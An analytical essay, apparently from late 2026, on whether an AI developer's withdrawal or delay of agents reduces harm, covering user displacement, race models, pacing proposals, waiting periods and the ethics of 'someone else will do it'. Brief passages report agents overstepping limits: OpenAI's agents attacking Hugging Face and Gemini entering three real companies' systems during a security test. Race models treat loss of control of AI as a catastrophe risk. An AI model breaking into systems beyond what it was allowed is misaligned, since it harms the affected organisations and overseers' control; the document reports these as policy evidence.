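In March 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its technology in certain ways, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Fable 5 ban sparks global concern*. Anthropic sued the Defense Department over the designation, and nearly 40 employees of Google and OpenAI backed it in court.

The Pentagon had other suppliers. The Information reported that Google signed a classified AI deal with it despite opposition from employees. It isn't public whether Google's models now do the jobs that Anthropic refused, so the displacement rate for those jobs is unknown. It is probably high, because the Pentagon has a great deal of money, a strong wish to use AI, and several frontier developers to choose from.

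Anthropic's business grew elsewhere. Financial Times' *Anthropic closes in on OpenAI as US business use surges* reports that downloads of the Claude app tripled to 21 million in the month to March, while ChatGPT's rose by 5 percent. Publicity from the dispute may have helped, but Claude Code was booming at the time and probably explains much of the growth. Refusing some of one powerful customer's requests on principle at least didn't drive other customers away. A company that withdrew its agents would be refusing all of its customers, so it could not make up the loss through the others.

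### How readily users move

None of these cases involved a company closing a popular agent, but a large discount can show how users behave when they have a good reason to change supplier. OpenAI heavily discounted two of its smaller models, Terra and Luna, between July 27 and August 14, 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold, while use of Sol, which stayed at its normal price, rose 1.1-fold. Most of the share OpenAI gained came from other companies rather than from its own models. Nearly a third of the people who tried a discounted model kept using it.

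Many users left within days for a lower price alone, even though they could have stayed. If the product they were using had disappeared, even the reluctant ones would have had to choose something else.

Businesses have also shown that they can switch coding agents within a few months, though they evidently stay with one they like. Bratton's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* describes companies moving to Claude Code "en masse" between late 2025 and early 2026, often at the expense of GitHub Copilot and Cursor, which were both still on sale. Bratton also finds that Claude Code has since been hard to displace, despite rising costs and growing interest in Codex.

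### What the cases imply for the displacement rate

| Case | What customers lost | For how long | Where use went | What else changed | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 suspension | One model, by government order | 19 days | Mostly to older Claude models, some probably to OpenAI and Zhipu | GLM-5.2 launched; the government restricted GPT-5.6 | Uncertain; low as a share of all Anthropic use |
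| Fable 5 refusals | Single tasks | Since June | To Opus 4.8 by default, some perhaps to Codex | GPT-5.6 launched at a lower price | Low for most users, high for those with blocked work |
| Mythos Preview | Nothing they already had | 2 months | To models already on sale | Claude Code was booming | Near zero until rivals caught up after about 3 months |
| Pentagon dispute | Certain military uses | Since March | Probably to other frontier developers | Claude's popularity was rising | Probably high |

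Few users moved to competitors when Anthropic could offer its own substitute. Fable users could use Opus 4.8, and people who wanted Mythos could use Claude Code. When Anthropic refused a use outright, as it did with certain military uses, the customer had a strong reason to look for a competitor that would allow it.

A company that stopped offering agents altogether could still sell a chatbot, but most programmers would probably switch to Codex instead. In June, most customers stayed with Claude by using older models, which the company would no longer let work as agents either. The June figures are therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast of how many users would leave.

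For everyday coding, where several companies sell similar products, a reasonable guess is that 80 to 95 percent of the withdrawn agent's use would move to substitutes within a few months. The share would be lower for jobs that only the withdrawn agent could do well, like the project that stalled without Fable, at least until a rival caught up. If 95 percent of use moved, the withdrawal would lower total harm only if the substitutes were less than about 5 percent more dangerous per task than the agent they replaced. If 80 percent moved, that limit would be about 25 percent.

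Delaying an agent that nobody has used yet is a more promising form of restraint. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without losing customers, and the delay gave defenders time to prepare. The advantage ended when a competitor's model arrived, so the value of a delay depends mostly on how fast competitors are moving.

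## Would rivals slow down or speed up?

When one company holds back, its rivals can take advantage or slow down too. In autumn 2026 economists published two models of this choice, and an experiment showed how people behave in a similar race. Meanwhile, AI companies were trying what they call pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Nearly all of this evidence is about the speed of research, so it applies only indirectly to a halt in agent sales.

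### A race between three companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three frontier developers in a race that starts when AI can do machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which trains stronger models. The more it puts into capability research, the sooner it finishes, though with diminishing returns. Cutting capability research from 50 to 25 percent of a company's computing power increases its time to finish only from 18 months to about 22, because computing power keeps growing.

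During the race, a company could lose control of an AI system. The risk grows as models become more capable and as they improve faster, and it shrinks as safety researchers learn more. Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also means dangerous systems run for longer. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of the extra learning is larger than the added risk from the longer exposure, so a slower race is safer.

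A catastrophe at any one of the three companies wipes out all of them. Without a catastrophe, each company keeps its ordinary value and one also wins a large commercial prize. A company that finishes a year before its two rivals, who finish together, has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three finish at the same time.

Each company chooses the research share that suits it best, given what the others do. Gan shows that a racing company accepts one more month of delay only if

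V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π.

- V is the amount by which the total danger falls if all the companies take one more month.
- N is the number of companies, here 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a reward is worth if it arrives a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 percent.
- κ (kappa) measures how much a head start matters. At Gan's value of 0.075, each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08.
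- π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain, here one half.

With these values, the right-hand side is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month.

The threshold for delaying alone is high for two reasons. If one of the three companies takes an extra month while the others carry on, it loses 0.25 percent of its expected reward because the reward comes later, and another 2.5 percent because a rival is more likely to win the prize. It also removes only a third of V, since the other two companies are as dangerous as before. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if V is at least 8.25 percent, three times the combined loss.

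A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competing developer equally, removes both problems. All three companies slow down together, so the danger falls by the full V and no company's chance of winning changes. The only drawback is that the reward comes later, so the hurdle drops to 0.25 percent. Companies acting separately require 33 times as much safety to accept a month's delay.

| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
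|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The second row suggests that the prize mainly drives the race, but that conclusion depends partly on the order of the calculation. If the companies still competed for the prize but each took full account of the danger it created, they would put only 3.1 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would be 33 percent. The companies race at full speed only if they both compete for the prize and neglect the danger to others.

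### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan then holds one company at a low research share and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if only that company holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even when one company almost stops its research, its rivals still put 35 percent of their computing power into their own research. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is a large reduction for one company to achieve but only 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone.

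The rivals slow down because the restrained company has almost no chance of winning, which leaves two companies competing. A month's lead then adds slightly more to a company's chance of winning, but each company can also expect a larger reward, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. The second effect is stronger in Gan's baseline, where the gain from a month's lead falls from 2.5 to about 2.25 percent of the expected reward.

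With a smaller prize, the same withdrawal would make the rivals speed up. When the companies are level, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is worth more than N(N−2) times a company's ordinary value, where N is the number of companies. For three companies, the threshold is three times the ordinary value, and Gan's baseline is exactly at this threshold. If the prize were worth half a company's ordinary value, even a near-total withdrawal would slightly increase the gain from a month's lead. Whether rivals would slow down or speed up therefore depends on how much more the winner earns than the losers, which nobody knows yet.

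The results also depend on how dangerous the race is. If a full-speed race carried a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, the racing companies' hurdle would be 1.7 percent a month, or 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule. A common rule would reduce the risk to 3.8 percent. If one company's restraint again achieved a little over a quarter of that reduction, the risk would fall to about 19 percent.

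More safety research does not stop the race either. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the companies raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent because going faster seems safer. The risk still falls, to 54 percent, but the same safety work would bring it to 4 percent under a common rule.

### If everyone published everything

Full openness would slow the race as much as a common rule. If every company published each discovery about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would give no advantage in the contest for the prize. Each company's research would also speed up all the others, so each would have to take into account all the danger it added. The hurdle would fall to r, the same 0.25 percent as under a common rule.

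In practice, companies fall far short of this ideal of openness. They keep much of their research private, and a delay before publication gives the discoverer a head start. Gan also leaves out that publication helps foreign developers. Open-weight releases such as Kimi K3.1 Pro come from companies that are behind, while the leading companies keep their best methods private and so still have a lead to defend.

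### What the numbers rest on

Gan did not measure the 8.3 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and then chose κ to produce that result. If the race took less than about 13 months, no value of κ would produce it.

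Each company in the model also chooses one research share and keeps it until the end, so it can't respond to a rival. The model leaves out the income companies earn from customers along the way. So the results are more useful for showing which forces matter than for predicting a percentage.

The last simplification matters especially for agents. In Gan's baseline, customers receive 45 percent of each company's computing power. A company that stopped serving customers and put that share into capability research would finish in 14.6 months instead of 18. In reality, the lost sales would leave it with less money for new computing power, which the model assumes keeps doubling every six months. Even so, the company would also have to limit its research to be sure of slowing the race.

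### When companies can watch each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about self-restraint. In their model, two companies can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a full-speed race. Safety, which could mean the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a steady but slower pace. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both companies' profits, and it may become more likely the further ahead that company gets.

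Two level companies do better by pacing together than by racing together if

λ ≥ (1−g)(α−β).

Here λ (lambda) is the steady rate of disaster that would be as costly as the danger of racing, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full-speed development. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's increases, so α−β is each company's profit growth when they advance together. If racing would raise profits by 20 percent a year and safety advances at half of full speed, pacing lowers annual profit growth by 10 percentage points. Pacing is then worthwhile if λ is at least 10 percent a year.

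Each company must also resist the temptation to overtake the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that both companies race when the danger is low. When it is high, they pace even without a law or agreement, because racing would threaten their own profits. At moderate levels of danger, either outcome can last, because each company does what it expects the other to do. Faster safety progress and more patient companies make pacing easier to sustain.

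In the middle case, a visible act of restraint could matter beyond its direct effect, because it might change what the rival expects. The companies in Gan's model have no chance to influence a rival this way, which is one reason they race even when the risk is 75 percent. But Fudenberg and Koh don't try to predict which outcome real companies would settle on, and their model has only two companies.

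In the pacing outcome, a company that is ahead advances a certain distance beyond the safe level and then waits, while the follower moves at full speed until it catches up. So if a leading AI company paused and its competitors kept racing, that alone would not show that pacing had failed. It would depend on what the companies did once the competitors caught up.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can work on a new model for months before anyone outside sees it, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain by cheating. This is a problem for the proposal to build strong models without selling agents, because competitors learn a good deal about each other from products on sale. If a company used its best agents only internally, its rivals would know less about what it had and might speed up out of fear. The company could reduce that fear by letting outsiders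 verify its progress.

### What players do when they fall behind

Economic models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead reports how 338 people behaved when they played a race game in pairs. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round.

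In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), players each got 1 per round if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If they differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100, or half of that in a tie, but then risked losing everything. For example, if the maximum risk was 60 percent and the winner had chosen unsafe development half the time, the chance of losing everything was 30 percent.

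These rules imply the following average rewards in a nine-round race, the average length, if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, a player does best by matching the choice it expects from its rival, safe or unsafe, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle case.

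Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that players responded to each other. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last choice had been unsafe.

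Falling behind also mattered, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised their odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The pattern seems to reverse among players whose own last choice was unsafe, with those ahead more likely to make another unsafe choice.

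In this game the danger fell only on the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. The players also weren't running companies. Still, the finding that unsafe choices provoke more unsafe choices fits both economic models better than it fits the simple explanation that reckless people cause races. It also suggests that restraint by one side can lead the other to show restraint, as long as the other side sees it.

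Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game and found no common strategy. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score, and rewording the task could change their choices.

### The September essay and the replies

AI companies had begun to discuss pacing before the economists published. Lifland and colleagues report that in late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. After its agents attacked Hugging Face that month, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold.

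In mid-September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had concluded that progress was accelerating because AI was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The attack on Hugging Face also persuaded him that the industry needed more time. He had seen little value in the 2023 calls for a pause because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling agents. He now argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

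The essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step and did not promise to slow down while others raced.

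Fudenberg and Koh record that the heads of rival companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, voiced support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that the industry should police itself. He agreed that commercial incentives were producing a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares.

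Companies can express support without changing what they do, and in both economic models a company can prefer a slower race but keep racing. Their later actions are better evidence. By the end of October, Google had launched its Gemini agent, Meta had released Muse Spark Open and Moonshot had launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the industry evidently had not stopped competing on products.

But the launches don't show that the essay failed to influence research. The companies had probably done most of the work before it appeared, and a developer that slowed its research in September might not release fewer products until the following year. Meta and Moonshot were also behind the leaders. The launches fit both Fudenberg and Koh's explanation and the view that people take more risks when they are losing, because under either one, followers would keep racing even if the leaders had started to pace.

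Embedded evaluators spread more easily. Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. He also said that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in late September, had called for similar steps across the industry. He sees this as a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. He says that when recruits turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it.

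That may well be true of practices that barely slow a company down. An evaluator in the office doesn't reduce a company's chance of winning Gan's prize by much, but a slower research programme does, and rivals have less reason to copy it. Amodei also acknowledges a tension in the strategy, since a leader has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field by being ahead.

### Anthropic's measures in November

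On November 30 Anthropic went further and delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, until January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

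Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier, its staff will not use that model for research on improving future models. Amodei wants a law that would set the period at 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer and let a government agency extend it.

Anthropic's commitment restricts its internal use of a new model for 14 days but does not prevent it from selling the model during that time. This is almost the reverse of a company that withholds agents from customers but keeps using them itself. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish between delays that apply only inside a company and "uniform" ones that also apply to customers. Without a uniform delay, outsiders could do AI research with a new model while the developer's own researchers had to wait.

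Investors took the announcement well. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites Reuters for a rise of about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading. The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price a week earlier.

The reaction shows that a modest delay need not frighten shareholders, but not that investors reward restraint. The share price had been volatile since the company went public, and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which some investors may have seen as a sign of technical strength. A company that announced it would stop selling agents would be giving up a large part of its revenue, and would be unlikely to get the same response.

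Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants pacing. It is too early to tell whether any rival will match Anthropic's measures or use the six weeks to get ahead.

### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how quickly AI would advance once it does much of its own research. Two groups used the model to estimate how much Anthropic's measures would delay AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delay to the full automation of AI research and to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.

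| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 months | Lifland |
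| 60–90-day waiting period | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas with existing models during the six weeks and put the improvements into the January run. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this build-up of unused ideas an "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as a reason to restrict the use of new models instead of their training. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but even a week would be small compared with the six-week delay.

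A waiting period causes a longer delay because it applies again to each new model. Researchers always have to work with a slightly older one, and the lost time adds up. Later milestones come after more rounds of waiting, which explains much of the difference between the two sets of estimates. A 14-day period would delay the automation of AI research by an estimated two weeks and superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay is still modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, the best model already in use is only slightly worse than the one researchers are waiting for.

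All these figures are uncertain. Lifland's are medians from wide ranges, and those for the longer period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company could evade the rule by claiming that a new version was not significantly better than the last. To prevent this, annawang suggests that developers send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version and use that version internally only for safety testing until a fixed number of days later.

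None of the waiting periods comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland is more positive and values the practice Anthropic will get in operating such a rule. But he believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and would probably require an agreement with China.

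A limit on research computing could provide more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of AI's self-improvement by a year. elifland and romeo would ideally combine such a cap with a waiting period, because the cap would take effect immediately and the waiting period only gradually.

The delay estimates also show what a company would lose by adopting such a rule alone. Lifland's white-collar milestone is the finishing line in Gan's model, so the two can be combined. If three companies start level and the rivals keep their speed, a four-week delay lowers the restrained company's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 32 percent. The two or three days lost to Anthropic's training delay barely change that chance, so its rivals have little reason to speed up or slow down. A 60-to-90-day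 waiting period would lower it to between 26 and 28 percent, and the world might gain little because the other two companies could still finish on time. If all three had to wait, each would keep its one-in-three chance, and the race would take three and a half to five months longer.

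## Is "someone else will do it" a good reason to sell agents?

A company that expects its rivals to carry on regardless may conclude that it might as well sell agents too. Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. If the company doesn't sell agents, other suppliers will provide them anyway.
2. Holding back would therefore prevent no harm.
3. So the company may sell them.
4. If its agents are safer than the ones that would replace them, selling is the best thing it can do.

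Politicians have long defended arms exports by arguing that sales to an oppressive regime do no extra harm, because the regime would buy its weapons somewhere else. Christensen, a political theorist at the University of Essex, calls this the "inconsequence argument" and, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, gives the former British foreign secretary Philip Hammond as an example of a politician who used it.

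The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined a family of such arguments in the essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He found the "someone else will do it" argument very hard to challenge for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences, as he broadly did. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for an ethics course, he accepted that an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but thought people often misjudge which actions those are.

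A company needs the excuse that "someone else will do it" only if it thinks the world would be better off without the product. Anthropic doesn't think that about the agents it sells, but Mitchell and colleagues think it about fully autonomous agents. The argument therefore matters most for a company that agrees with them and is tempted to sell such agents anyway.

### Objections that need some customers to stop

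If one company stopped selling agents, other suppliers might not replace all of the lost use. If 80 to 95 percent of it moved to equally safe agents, the company's decision would still prevent roughly 5 to 20 percent of the harm its agents would have caused.

Dismissing 5 percent as negligible is an example of what Glover called the "size illusion". Someone reasons, usually correctly, that a donation won't make a significant difference to a famine, then concludes that it won't make a significant difference to anyone. Suppose that a company's agents carry out a billion tasks a year and that one in 100,000 causes a serious loss. If 95 percent of the tasks move to equally safe agents and the rest aren't done by agents, the total falls from 10,000 losses to 9,500. That would spare 500 customers a serious loss, even though the industry's accident rate would hardly change.

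Many sellers can also cause harm together, each adding an amount too small to trace. Glover imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a hundred beans for lunch. If every bandit takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, yet they all go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for one lunch's worth of harm, and he called the reasoning the principle of divisibility. Companies may be weakening their customers' habit of checking an agent's work in much the same way. If five companies contribute equally, each is responsible for about a fifth of the result, even if nobody can measure that share.

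This principle doesn't help when someone else would do all the harm that one person declines to do. If one bandit leaves some beans and another is waiting to take them, the villagers lose just as much of their lunch.

Some harms instead have a sharp threshold, like an election in which further votes change nothing once a candidate has a majority. Hacking ability may work this way, because anyone can already download GLM-5.3 and one more supplier of similar skills adds little. The "someone else" argument is therefore strongest for deliberate misuse and weaker for everyday accidents, where each task adds its own small risk.

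### Objections that hold even if every customer switches

The best-known case of complete substitution comes from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, has poor health and small children, and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but the chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job would otherwise go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal.

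If only consequences count, George should take the job, because he would support his family and probably slow the research down. Williams thought this verdict ignored George's integrity. In Williams's view, people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make him who he is.

A utilitarian could try to reach the same answer by counting indirect effects. *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page, lists two kinds, the psychological effect on George and the precedent he would set for others. Williams doubted that these were enough. If taking the job is right, George's guilt is irrational, and a utilitarian has little reason to give way to it.

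George's case only partly applies to an AI company. A company has no conscience to betray, although its founders and engineers do. An engineer who thinks autonomous agents are wrong has the same reason as George to refuse to build them. Agents also have far more innocent uses than nerve gas. Someone who considers them useful but risky can accept Williams's point and still sell them, because selling them wouldn't violate any deep commitment.

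A separate worry is that the seller may be complicit in the harm. Gardner argues in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that a person can take part in someone else's wrong only by causally contributing to it. But a person can contribute to a result without changing it. If a burglar forces a door with a crowbar from one shop, that shop's crowbar helped to open the door, even though the shop next door sold the same model. In the same way, a company whose agent carries out an attack has contributed to it, even if the attacker could have used another company's agent.

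This objection applies only when a customer does wrong, so it doesn't cover an honest programmer whose agent refunds everyone twice by mistake. It is also weaker against a company that tried hard to keep attackers out than against one that knew what its customer intended.

In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen makes a further objection in consequentialist terms. Christensen accepts that one dealer's weapons may replace another's, but argues that a sale can also express disregard for the people those weapons will hurt, which harms them too. This harm adds up across sellers, because a second dealer's disregard doesn't cancel the first's. For AI agents, the objection fits a contract with an abusive government much better than a subscription for an online shop.

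A company's withdrawal could also have indirect effects, even if all its customers bought agents elsewhere. Glover described "spirals", in which a small act sets off larger ones. For example, voting for a party that is sure to lose can help keep it from collapsing. Withdrawing might likewise encourage engineers at other companies to object, or give legislators evidence that a frontier developer takes the danger seriously. But it might do neither, so a consequentialist who relies on this argument has to show that a spiral is likely.

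Glover found the question "What if everyone did it?" less useful, because the answer depends on how one describes the act. The result might be bad if every company sold agents, but it might be good if every company sold them only when its own were safer than the alternatives.

It may also be unfair for a company not to do its part, even when doing so wouldn't change the outcome. If its rivals had stopped selling agents and it kept selling them, it would be taking advantage of their sacrifice. It isn't doing that while nobody else is holding back.

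### When every company uses the argument

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can each justify selling agents by saying that the other two will sell them anyway. If this is the only reason all three sell agents, each is right about the others, but together they bring about a result that perhaps none of them wants. The claim is true partly because the other companies accept the same argument.

The claim that someone else will do it was also less true in the past. When Anthropic released Claude Code, OpenAI and Google had no comparable coding agent on sale. They were probably already working on theirs, but a company that goes first can't say that customers already have an alternative.

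Glover saw a related danger. If people believed that acts that seem wrong are fine when they make no difference, they would use that belief to rationalise terrible behaviour, often on bad evidence. One solution he considered was to keep the idea among a few people who could apply it carefully. Companies can hardly do that, because they have to explain themselves to customers, staff and investors.

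Sam Altman of OpenAI has rejected one version of this excuse. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in September 2026, he called it dangerous for a company to say that it will slow down only if its rivals do, according to Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026). He argued that a company has a duty to make its systems safe whatever its competitors do. OpenAI still sells agents, so Altman evidently thinks it can meet that duty without withdrawing them.

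### "Ours are safer"

The claim that selling is the best choice also has a parallel in the arms trade. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines a defence British politicians have given for arming Saudi Arabia, according to which such sales can be permissible and even laudable when they displace a worse supplier.

Whether "someone else will do it" is a good reason for an AI company to sell agents depends on where its customers would go if it stopped. The argument has some force for attackers, who could switch to a model with weaker safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, Claude's safeguards against hacking held up far better than GLM-5.3's. The argument has less force for honest programmers, because most would move to another leading company's agent, and there is little public evidence that one is much safer than another. Several of these companies have had agents break into other people's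 systems. Google confirmed that Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Google said that the model stopped each time it recognised that the systems were real.

Every seller also has a financial reason to believe that its product is the safe one. A company could support its safety claim by publishing accident rates and letting outsiders check them. If it sells mainly to keep customers away from worse agents, it should want laws that restrict those agents, even if the laws hurt its own business somewhat.

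Even if well supported, the claim that someone else will sell agents would justify only sales to customers who would otherwise use something worse. It wouldn't justify advertising to people who had no plans to use an agent.

### The argument from influence

Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy on different grounds. He argues that by taking part in the industry, a careful company can reduce the danger from its competitors' AI as well as its own. He describes three ways this can happen. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices can attract talented people, which puts pressure on competitors to adopt similar practices. And its published analyses of risk can help the public oversee the industry.

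He calls this the "race to the top", and stresses that it doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. His main evidence is that other companies become interested in a practice once recruits cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. He asks new recruits to pass this on, and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Amodei grants that leading also speeds up the field, and he admits to mistakes. But he thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall. He says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

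This is a better argument than "someone else will do it", but the two are hard to reconcile. A company that claims withdrawing an agent would make no difference has to explain why adopting a safety practice would make so much. The likely explanation is that rivals can copy a safety practice cheaply, but that would mean setting an example works best for the measures that affect profits least.

The argument also supports selling agents only as far as a company's influence depends on those sales. Mowshowitz points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can race to the top from second place. Anthropic could probably drop Claude Code and remain an important developer. But if it banned all agent use and could no longer afford to build frontier models, it would have far less to offer recruits, and rivals would have less reason to watch it.

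Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic leads its rivals not only to copy some of its safety practices but also to race it towards superintelligence. That might be worthwhile if the safety practices this competition produces were good enough to make superintelligence safe, but Mowshowitz considers them woefully inadequate.

He likes the hiring mechanism but thinks it could mislead other companies. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice the interviewer will approve of, which would exaggerate how much recruits care about it. Amodei's account is also the only evidence given for how well the mechanism works. The evidence would be more convincing if people at the other companies said they had changed a practice because recruits cared about it.

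Karpf doubts that the industry can be trusted to police itself, even if its leaders mean well, as he accepts Amodei does. He says Amodei has consistently called for regulation, but only of a kind that favours Anthropic, and he expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that someone doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for one. He compares the evaluators instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

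Karpf wrote in September. In November, Amodei asked for a law requiring embedded evaluators at every frontier company, which addresses part of the objection but not the question of pay. The rest of the objection still applies to any restraint that a company can reverse when it becomes expensive. Anthropic gave up its planned limits on Fable 5 after less than two weeks of strong competition.

### What the world would lose

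People who oppose slowing down point first to the benefits of AI. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, expects large gains in medicine, science and the fight against poverty, and each year of delay makes people who are ill or poor now wait longer for those gains.

The objection that society would lose the benefits of agents is weak when only one company withdraws, because other companies' agents would do most of the same work. The withdrawal would prevent little harm for the same reason. If 95 percent of the work moves to equally good agents, 95 percent of the benefit remains. Critics can't consistently say that a withdrawal would change nothing and that society would lose a great deal from it. The loss would be larger for the few jobs that only the withdrawn agent could do, and much larger if every company stopped.

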